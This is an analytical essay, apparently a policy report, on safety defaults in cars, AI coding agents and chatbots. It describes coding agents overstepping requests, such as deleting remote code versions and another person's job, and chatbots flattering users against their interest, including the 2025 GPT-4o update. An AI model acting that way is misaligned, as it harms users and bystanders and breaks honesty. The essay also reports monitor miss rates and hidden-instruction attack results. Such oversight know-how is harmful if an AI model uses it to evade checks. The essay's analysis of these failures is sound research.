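NHTSA did not accept drivers' misuse of these systems as a complete defense for carmakers. Its investigators wrote in June 2022 that misuse "does not necessarily preclude a system defect" (Fortune, 2022). They had examined crashes into emergency vehicles that an attentive driver should have seen an average of eight seconds before impact. NHTSA later called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers with few limits on where they could use Autopilot (quoted in MotorBiscuit).

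In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles, nearly all of its cars on American roads, to make Autopilot's attention checks stricter. It did so with a software update, which cost far less than replacing an airbag. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in April 2024, after experts judged the updated software still unsafe. The agency was relying on its power over defects, as it often has since the 1970s, instead of writing a standard for every carmaker.

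In October 2025 NHTSA opened another investigation, covering 2,882,566 Teslas by PBS's count, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations with FSD on. Six of the early reports described crashes after a Tesla ran a red light. According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), the agency escalated a separate investigation of 3.2 million cars in March 2026, over concerns that FSD may not detect problems or warn drivers when visibility is poor.

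### The position in late 2026

Current Teslas monitor the steering and use a cabin camera to track the driver's eyes and head. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that some owners get around this monitoring with sunglasses, doll heads or photographs of themselves. NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep or inattentive in moving Teslas. One owner who sleeps at the wheel told NBC that "the taboo has fallen away" as the driver-assistance system improved. The videos can't show how common this is, but his explanation suggests that a better system may need stricter monitoring, because its driver has fewer reminders that it can fail.

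In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the transportation secretary whether the camera works when a driver covers it or wears sunglasses. He also objected to a message encouraging drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD". *Musk promotes blatant Tesla FSD misuse as crash lawyers rejoice* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk shared a video the same month of a 98-year-old who admitted he didn't watch the road.

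Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) still required supervision in late November, when the company was releasing a new version. In *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, Osmonbekov (2026) describes how Tesla advertises FSD to old people as a way to stay independent. A lawyer she interviewed said that the people who would gain most from a self-driving car are often the least able to supervise one. Tesla faces pressure from the courts too. In 2025, a Miami jury ordered it to pay $243 million over a fatal Autopilot crash.

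European regulators imposed conditions before letting drivers use FSD. The Dutch authority approved it in April 2026 after eighteen months of assessment, and Dutch owners must complete a tutorial and answer a quiz before using it. Popa reports that five other EU countries had accepted the Dutch approval by September. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany objected that the name was misleading, but kept the old name in the United States. A quiz and an accurate name can correct false beliefs about what the car can do, but they are less effective with a driver who knows the risk and is bored.

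The public has trouble judging any of this. The Dutch safety assessment is confidential at Tesla's request. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that the American records of those crashes are redacted. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Edward Markey complained that Tesla had promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete statistics (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

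### Are better safeguards available?

IIHS began rating the safeguards in partial driving automation systems in 2024 to push carmakers to improve them. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) covers 14 systems from nine companies. IIHS rated one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor.

| Requirement | Systems that fully met it |
|---|---|
| Detects when the driver's eyes or hands are not ready | 0 of 14 |
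| Gives two kinds of warning within 10 seconds, then escalates before 20 | 4 of 14 |
| Slows the car within 35 seconds, calls for help and prevents a restart | 1 of 14 |
| Works only with seat belts fastened and other key safety features on | 3 of 14 |

IIHS rated both Tesla systems poor, though it tested software from before the December 2023 recall. Weak safeguards were common across the industry, so Tesla's owners and management can't fully explain them. Technical difficulty can't either, because at least one system did well in each category and IIHS thought a software update could fix some of the faults. Carmakers had little reason to add warnings that would annoy their customers when part of the protection went to strangers.

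These ratings describe a system's design and do not measure crashes. This matters because drivers can satisfy a monitor without paying attention, as the Autopilot study shows. A performance standard for monitoring would need to test whether drivers notice hazards in time, preferably after weeks of learning how the system behaves.

### Have rules delayed safer cars?

Some critics think regulation has done more harm by delaying fully driverless cars. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer make this case in R Street's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*. (Frazier has also called for an IIHS-style testing body for AI.) In 2017 Congress considered two bills that would have created a federal framework for driverless cars and overridden some state rules, but both failed after safety groups, unions, trial lawyers and insurers objected. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from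 2018 to 2024, and Frazier and Thierer argue that introducing driverless cars earlier would have saved many of them.

One large driverless fleet crashes less often than human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in the same areas and years. Because companies must report even trivial bumps involving automated vehicles, the researchers read each report and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles.

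The advantage varied by city, from 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles to 35 percent in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). 快科技's account of the study, *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), adds that the taxis did not use highways and drove nearly half their miles empty, which reduces the number of people who can get hurt. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that insurers want claims data before they treat automated miles differently.

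Waymo has since said that its cars are involved in 95 percent fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Deaths are harder to assess. The United States has roughly 1.25 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would average fewer than one death over 50 million miles. The IIHS study is therefore too small to show how many deaths driverless cars prevent.

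Waymo's record also doesn't apply to other companies. Osmonbekov reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, about eight times the average American rate. That comparison is probably unfair to Tesla, because Teoh and colleagues judged that only 22 percent of automated vehicles' reported crashes were, or might have been, serious enough to report to the police. At that share, about three of Tesla's crashes would count, or nearly 4 per million miles. That is close to the human rate in the IIHS study and three times Waymo's, although three crashes are too few for a firm conclusion.

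The failed bills can account for very few of the 278,000 deaths. Even if driverless taxis had covered ten times as many miles as in the IIHS study and never killed anyone, they would have prevented about six deaths, based on the average number of deaths per mile. Preventing 1 percent of the deaths would have taken more than 200 billion miles, over 4,000 times the distance in the study. No change in the law could have produced enough working driverless cars to drive that far by 2024.

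The argument is stronger for the years ahead. If driverless cars someday replaced nearly all human driving and cut deaths by 68 percent, each year of delay would mean about 27,000 more American deaths. A rule that kept a fleet like Waymo's off the road would then lead to many more deaths. The argument doesn't apply to stricter attention monitoring, because cars that depend on a human supervisor have not shown the same benefit.

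Not every rule would cause delay. The former NHTSA adviser, who opposes both a ban and a pause, wants regulators to set operating limits and issue permits. Teoh and colleagues had to sort crash reports by hand and warn this won't be possible as fleets grow. If companies had to report crashes and mileage in a standard format, regulators could let the safer fleets expand and restrict the others.

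## Approval settings in AI coding agents

To fix a bug, an AI coding agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands on the programmer's computer and tries again if a test fails. It may stop to ask the user for approval before a step that could do damage. These requests are a nuisance for programmers, much like Autopilot's reminders to turn the wheel are for drivers.

Coding agents ask for approval because they sometimes do more than the user wanted. Anthropic, which sells an agent called Claude Code, keeps an internal log of such cases. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted versions of the code from a remote server, and another that tried to alter a live database. When a user said "cancel my job", an agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, although that job could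 have been a colleague's. These agents were trying to help, but an agent can also follow harmful instructions that an outsider has hidden in material it reads.

### How users stop the questions

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the default until August 2026, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the internet. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a user can instead let the agent edit files freely, write a rule that allows certain commands, or choose bypass mode, which turns off nearly all prompts and safety checks. In plan mode, the agent proposes a plan, which the user accepts or rejects as a whole before any editing starts.

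By the summer of 2026, many users had reduced how often Claude Code asked for their approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About 62 percent of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25 percent of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands, and many rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

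OpenAI found the same habit among internal users of its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of them had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run any Python program.

When Claude Code asked for approval, users granted 97 percent of its requests. That figure alone doesn't prove they were careless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent, and OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99 percent of the requests it handles. Users rejected 39 percent of plans, which suggests that they do read and object when a decision seems worth their time. But users may also reject a plan because they prefer another design, without noticing any danger.

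In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Only 47.7 percent said they read the requests carefully, 20.6 percent said they approved them by default, and 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time. One programmer complained in an interview that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Approval prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and found that problems with how users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A prompt typically shows a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, a user who approves a short, routine-looking command that runs a script also approves everything in the script.

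### Testing whether people catch a dangerous command

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with the agent on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

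The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, a second AI model that reviews the agent's proposed actions, and it blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the testers or the check blocked a command that the other allowed, and the remaining figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester approved | Tester blocked |
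|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 800 | 137 |
| Automated check allowed | 110 | 6 |

Requiring both approvals would therefore have stopped 943 dangerous commands, six more than the automated check alone, too few to justify interrupting every user all day.

Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Part of that decline could be because testers who click through quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on.

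The testers were not working on their own code, and a mistake had no consequences for them. A programmer whose customers' records are at risk might check more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The study also can't show how often agents propose dangerous commands in ordinary work, because the researchers planted one in every session.

Anthropic was studying its own product shortly before promoting it. It did not publish how many harmless commands the check blocked in this study, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. But in an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, Anthropic found that the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent, so the high score probably doesn't come from indiscriminate blocking.

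People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these seven. They had only 18 prompts to read, all in plain language, and more than a third deserved a refusal. A programmer reads many more prompts, mostly harmless and written as computer commands. The contrast suggests that approval can work when prompts are few and clear.

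Letting people set rules in advance did not help. Yan had another group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions the assistant asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40 percent of the unwanted actions.

Evidence from real work is consistent with the tester study but weaker. Anthropic reviewed Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and another AI model graded the harm.

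### The change of default

Anthropic introduced the automated check, which it calls auto mode, as an option on March 24, 2026. On August 14 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. In late October, Anthropic began making it the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans. By November 12 it was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law.

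In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit project files without review, because programmers can usually undo such edits. Most other actions go to the checking model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A quick first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first one flagged. In Anthropic's earlier test, the second pass cut wrongful blocks from 8.5 percent of ordinary actions to 0.4 percent, but it also allowed more of the dangerous actions. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

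The approval prompts in Anthropic's coding agent were a form of active protection. Like seat belts, they protected only the people who used them, and many users had left them off. Anthropic replaced them with an automated check, a form of passive protection that works even when the user isn't paying attention.

No law required the change. Unlike the 1974 interlock, which gave users an extra task, auto mode removed one. Anthropic also stopped charging customers on individual and team plans for the extra computing the check uses, so price gave them no reason to avoid auto mode.

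Wrongly blocking an agent also does little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to do the job. A coding agent's check can therefore have an error rate that would be intolerable in a car's alcohol detector.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason, since customers get more from an agent that can work for hours without stopping. The company says customers using auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes, although the teams that adopted it may have been more productive anyway. The same incentive would have favoured removing the prompts even if the check had been less safe than leaving approval to users. Because the safer option was also more convenient here, the case is a poor guide to safety settings that slow the product down.

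Auto mode is also safer only in comparison with how most people review an agent's actions. An earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and Anthropic called it "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Harm to people who never chose the setting

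An agent can delete a colleague's work, break a service that strangers rely on or publish customers' data. The default check blocks many such actions, including mass deletion of cloud storage, changes to shared systems and the release of confidential data. Inside Anthropic, it stopped an agent that was about to shut down processes across a large cluster and destroy other jobs running on hundreds of processors. This protection also helps the user, because such accidents usually hurt her employer.

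Protection for other people is weaker when it depends on what the user meant. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated checks in three coding agents: Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, which is from the Chinese company Alibaba. In one simulated task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the check approved the deletion.

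The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which files, jobs or services the agent could touch, and reran the checks on the same actions.

| | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
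| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

These tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary work. The rates also can't be used to rank the products, because each check judged its own agent's actions, and only 24 of Claude Code's were out of scope. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor the information the agent had gathered indicated that the action was forbidden. Stating the limits reliably helped, but switching to a stronger checking model did not. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

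Clear instructions don't protect an outsider if the user knowingly accepts a risk to him. A user can override many of Claude Code's blocks by naming the dangerous action and approving it. To get past the strictest ones, such as the block on sending secrets outside the organisation, she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. The blocks mainly protect the user from actions she didn't want, and the outsider who would be harmed has no say.

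### Users who opt out and vendors that differ

Bypass mode is still available, and people who had already chosen another starting mode could keep it. The new default therefore has the least effect on users who had deliberately turned the checks off. Anthropic's 25 percent figure dates from before the change, so it doesn't measure how many of those users have since moved to auto mode.

An employer can make a safety setting mandatory instead of just a default. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company requires its own staff to run Codex in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and internet addresses a command can reach. An employer has good reason to impose this kind of private mandate, since it owns the code and bears much of the loss if something goes wrong, but someone working alone has no employer to impose one.

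OpenAI chose a different default for its customers. In mid-2026, Codex started in a sandbox with internet access off and asked the user before acting outside it, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Its automated reviewer was optional. The sandbox is also passive protection, and it removes most approval requests. In an example based on OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer judged the other 720 and refused seven.

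Anthropic paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test how well the two companies' agents resisted hidden instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against Codex with its automated reviewer. The difference probably has little to do with approval settings, because only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded against Claude models in bypass mode. OpenAI had also released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

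Customers may struggle to learn what a setting does. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely see or control. The Claude chatbot sometimes took actions marked "Needs approval" without asking. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for the remote web browser it operates.

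A common standard could narrow this information gap, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still lists open standards for AI permissions as work to be done. A useful test would have to count both the dangerous actions allowed and the harmless ones blocked, just as the federal braking rule tests for braking when nothing is in the way. Yang and colleagues say that anyone who publishes a miss rate should state what limits the user had set and what information was available to the check. In their experiment, one added sentence cut Codex's miss rate from 92 percent to 26 percent or less, so a company could make the same product look dangerous or safe through its wording of the requests.

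## Chatbots that flatter their users

Programmers find approval requests a nuisance, but most people enjoy hearing that they are right. A chatbot is sycophantic when it agrees with, validates or flatters its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The level of sycophancy is a safety setting that the chatbot's maker mostly controls. Drivers who don't fasten their seat belts usually know what the belts are for, but people who prefer a flattering chatbot may believe they have found a better adviser.

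Stanford (2026) reports that participants in its researchers' experiments could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. One reason is that chatbots rarely say outright that the user is right. For example, when a user admitted pretending to be unemployed for two years to test a girlfriend, a model replied in measured, academic language that the pretense seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

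### How ratings teach a model to agree

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company adjusts a model after its initial training. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Some signals measure whether a reply is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The company decides how much weight each signal gets.

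In a hypothetical example, a user wants to put her savings into a friend's restaurant. A frank reply scores 0.7 for quality and 0.5 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.5 for quality and 0.8 with users. If user ratings make up 30 percent of the total reward and quality the rest, the frank reply wins by 0.64 to 0.59. If user ratings make up 50 percent, the flattering reply wins by 0.65 to 0.60. The flattering reply wins whenever user ratings count for more than 40 percent, even if nobody at the company wants a chatbot that flatters.

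Users also rate the reply long before the restaurant succeeds or fails. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), Anderson, Kumar and colleagues argue that companies train on immediate approval because it is plentiful, while regret or progress towards a goal appears weeks later and is hard to measure.

Human ratings favour agreement less than this account might suggest. Researchers at Meta examined three large collections of human judgments in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). In the collection that favoured agreement most, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5 percent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent. In the collection that favoured it least, the figures were 15.8 and 14.3 percent. Much of the preference was for agreement with true claims.

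But there was a problem with personal matters that the average does not show. When users of an open ranking website made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the tilt towards the more agreeable reply was 23 percentage points. In a collection from annotators in five countries, designed to capture diverse values, the tilt in such cases was slightly towards the less agreeable reply. A company's choice of raters can therefore affect how much its model flatters.

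Product design can also increase flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Users may welcome a chatbot that remembers them without realising that it may also be less likely to correct them.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Among other changes, the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

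The update had looked good in testing, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy and sided with the users. By Sunday, April 27, it knew it had made a mistake. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

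The trial shows that users can approve of a product's individual replies even when its maker judges the product bad for them. OpenAI withdrew the product within days and without a legal order, which doesn't fit the carmakers' old belief that safety doesn't sell. A public backlash also gave the company a commercial reason to act. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block future launches. The commitment is voluntary, and outsiders can't check it as easily as they could count cars with automatic brakes.

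That August, however, users protested when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The backlash was so strong that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) says these customers preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth" and wanted more time to move their creative work. The company added controls for warmth and enthusiasm to its newer models, then retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026.

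By then only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users chose GPT-4o on a given day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people. Some of them complained that newer models had guardrails meant to discourage the relationships they had formed with the old one. The 0.1 percent figure understates demand, because people who did not pay could not choose GPT-4o, but the protests probably overstate it. The protests are also poor evidence that users want bad advice, since a friendly chatbot can still disagree with them.

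### An experiment on quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how flattery affects people in a dispute. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases on average.

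Two experiments followed. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read an AI reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers randomly varied its instructions so that it treated the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

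The table shows how average scores after flattering replies differed from those after critical ones. Repairing the conflict meant apologising, doing something to improve matters or changing one's behaviour.

| | Imagined dispute | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

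The journal version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment with 801 people. Some believed the reply they read came from a person, and others knew it came from an AI. Those who knew trusted it less, but its flattery swayed them just as much. The journal version also examines messages that participants wrote to the other person in an imagined dispute. 75 percent apologised or admitted fault after critical replies, compared with 50 percent after flattering ones.

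A chatbot that flatters one person in a quarrel can cause external harm, because the other person may never get an apology and had no say in which chatbot was consulted. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces are unlikely to solve the problem, since the harmful replies also bring users back. They want regulators to consider requiring sycophancy tests before a model is released.

The results from real disputes are harder to interpret than those from imagined ones. Nobody had established who was at fault, so some people may have been right to feel more justified. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, and they measured what people said they would do, not what they did.

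### An experiment on everyday decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people benefited from ordinary AI advice even though it was sycophantic. They recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each 10 decisions from a set of 30. The tasks included deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger, working out a tax bill, and splitting money between savings and shares. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then, at random, they either decided straight away, chatted for about three minutes with a chatbot made to resemble ChatGPT, or chatted with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

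The ordinary chatbot was biased towards the user, with 62 percent of the considerations it raised supporting the person's leaning. It still brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, although 82 percent of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted that it would push them further apart. Without a chat, the two sides made choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation is a common measure of how widely choices vary). The ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. It also improved accuracy on tasks that had a correct answer.

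Conlon and Schwardmann think people discounted the flattery they had come to expect and learned from the facts and opposing arguments that the chatbot did provide. The more flattering chatbot gave them less to learn from. The share of supporting considerations rose to 77 percent, and the gap narrowed by only 0.03 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no effect. The extra flattery therefore cancelled the benefit of the advice, but it did not make people's choices more extreme than if they had received no advice.

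People also rated the more flattering chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later conversation. The statistical evidence for the second difference is weak, but neither result suggests that a company would gain customers by flattering them more.

The economists then sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model supported users' leanings more than it opposed them, but this tendency did not increase after 2024. All the messages concerned the 30 tasks, so the comparison could miss a change in how chatbots discuss love, grief or a user's grand theory.

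### How both findings can be true

Conlon and Schwardmann mainly compared ordinary AI advice with no advice, while Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that took the other side. Suppose that willingness to repair a conflict averages 4.4 out of 7 after flattery and 4.9 after criticism. If people who had talked to nobody would have scored 4.9, flattery caused the whole difference, but if they would have scored 4.4, the critical chatbot caused it by making people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues' experiment had no group that received no advice, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

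The subject matter also differed. A chatbot's explanation of tax brackets may help someone who has never seen them, even if it comes with praise. In a quarrel, the chatbot gets only one side of the story, and the user's opinion of herself is at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral tasks and others, but their moral tasks involved small sums and strangers. They acknowledge that flattery may do more harm in conflicts between people or groups.

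They measured final choices, often with money at stake, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured feelings and intentions. Someone can leave a conversation more convinced they were right and still apologise the next day. Two people's choices can also move closer together without either improving, except in tasks with a known answer.

The findings on demand are also consistent with each other. Most people would rather hear that they acted reasonably than that they acted badly, but they may dislike more praise than usual. If so, competition would lead companies to supply only moderate flattery. That could still be too much, and neither experiment compared an ordinary chatbot with a somewhat franker one.

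Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, came closer to that comparison. They asked 557 people to guess the rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but someone might guess that they had to rise by two. Showing that person 8-10-12 makes the guess seem more certain without testing it. When an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 chose the further examples, 5.9 percent of people found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent when the examples were random sets of even numbers.

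An ordinary chatbot can therefore be better than no adviser but much worse than an impartial source. There is little sign that using one for practical decisions harms people. In personal disputes, however, some users probably prefer advice that serves them badly, and the information gap makes it hard for them to find out that it does.

### Companion chatbots and children

A companion chatbot acts as a friend, partner or confidant. The usual reason for respecting customers' choices is that they know their own interests best, but lawmakers seldom assume this of a 13-year-old. Even New Hampshire, which doesn't require adults to wear seat belts, requires children and teenagers to wear them. A parent could choose the chatbot for the child, but may never see the conversations.

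Deaths have made the subject urgent for lawmakers. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports on a Colorado girl who started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. One case cannot establish that a chatbot caused a death, but it shows why legislators have been unwilling to wait for statistics like those on car crashes, which took decades to collect.

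California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as requiring disclosure and safety protocols for interactions with minors, but some of its duties also cover adults.

| What the company must do | Users covered |
|---|---|
| Disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human | Everyone |
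| Maintain and publish a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, with referrals to crisis services | Everyone |
| By default, give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Users it knows are minors |
| Take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images and encouragement of sexual conduct | Users it knows are minors |

From July 2027, companies must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report on their crisis referrals. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law does not limit how much chatbots can flatter their users.

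In October 2025, Governor Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill because it might have led to a total ban on minors' use of chatbots. He went further in September 2026, signing bills that include limits on children's chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

New York's legislature passed a bill in June that would ban companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Pennsylvania's House passed its own children's chatbot bill in September.

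Congress has not agreed on a national rule. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in June 2026 covering safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes a second bipartisan proposal, which would require parental safeguards and bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals, which conflict with a package the House had already passed. Several senators called the House package "toothless".

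### Loopholes, privacy and missing evidence

Technology companies have opposed state laws, and McQue reports that they are also helping to write them in ways that would exempt some of their key products. The definition of a companion therefore matters a great deal. A teenager can confide in a general assistant sold for homework, so a law limited to products advertised as companions would miss many of the conversations that worry parents. But a law covering every chatbot could stop the same teenager from getting help with algebra.

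Opponents also object on privacy grounds. The Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026) reports that a ranking Republican criticised the Pennsylvania bill as invasive. Any rule for minors makes it important to know which users are minors, and a company can only ask for proof or guess. OpenAI has introduced age prediction for ChatGPT in most markets.

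Guessing users' ages creates errors like those of an alcohol detector, although they are easier to correct. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 10 million of them minors, and misclassifies 5 percent of each group. It would miss 500,000 minors and treat 4.5 million adults as minors. Nearly a third of the accounts it restricted would belong to adults. These adults would get a more limited chatbot until they proved their age, which may mean showing an identity document.

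Nobody yet has good evidence on whether these laws reduce harm. SB 243 is less than a year old, its first official reports are due in 2027, and suicides have too many causes for a simple before-and-after comparison to be convincing. Disclosure alone may do little, since adults in Cheng and colleagues' third experiment were no less open to flattery when they knew it came from an AI. A break reminder is active protection, and children may learn to dismiss it, as the Autopilot drivers learned to dismiss their reminders.

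### What the law should require

The strongest candidates for a mandate are a ban on sexual content for minors and a duty to respond safely when any user mentions suicide. Testers can check both with scripted conversations, and few users have a legitimate reason to want them removed. The suicide rule needs no age check because it would apply to everyone. Companies that already meet these standards would bear little extra cost, and their competitors could no longer gain users by ignoring them.

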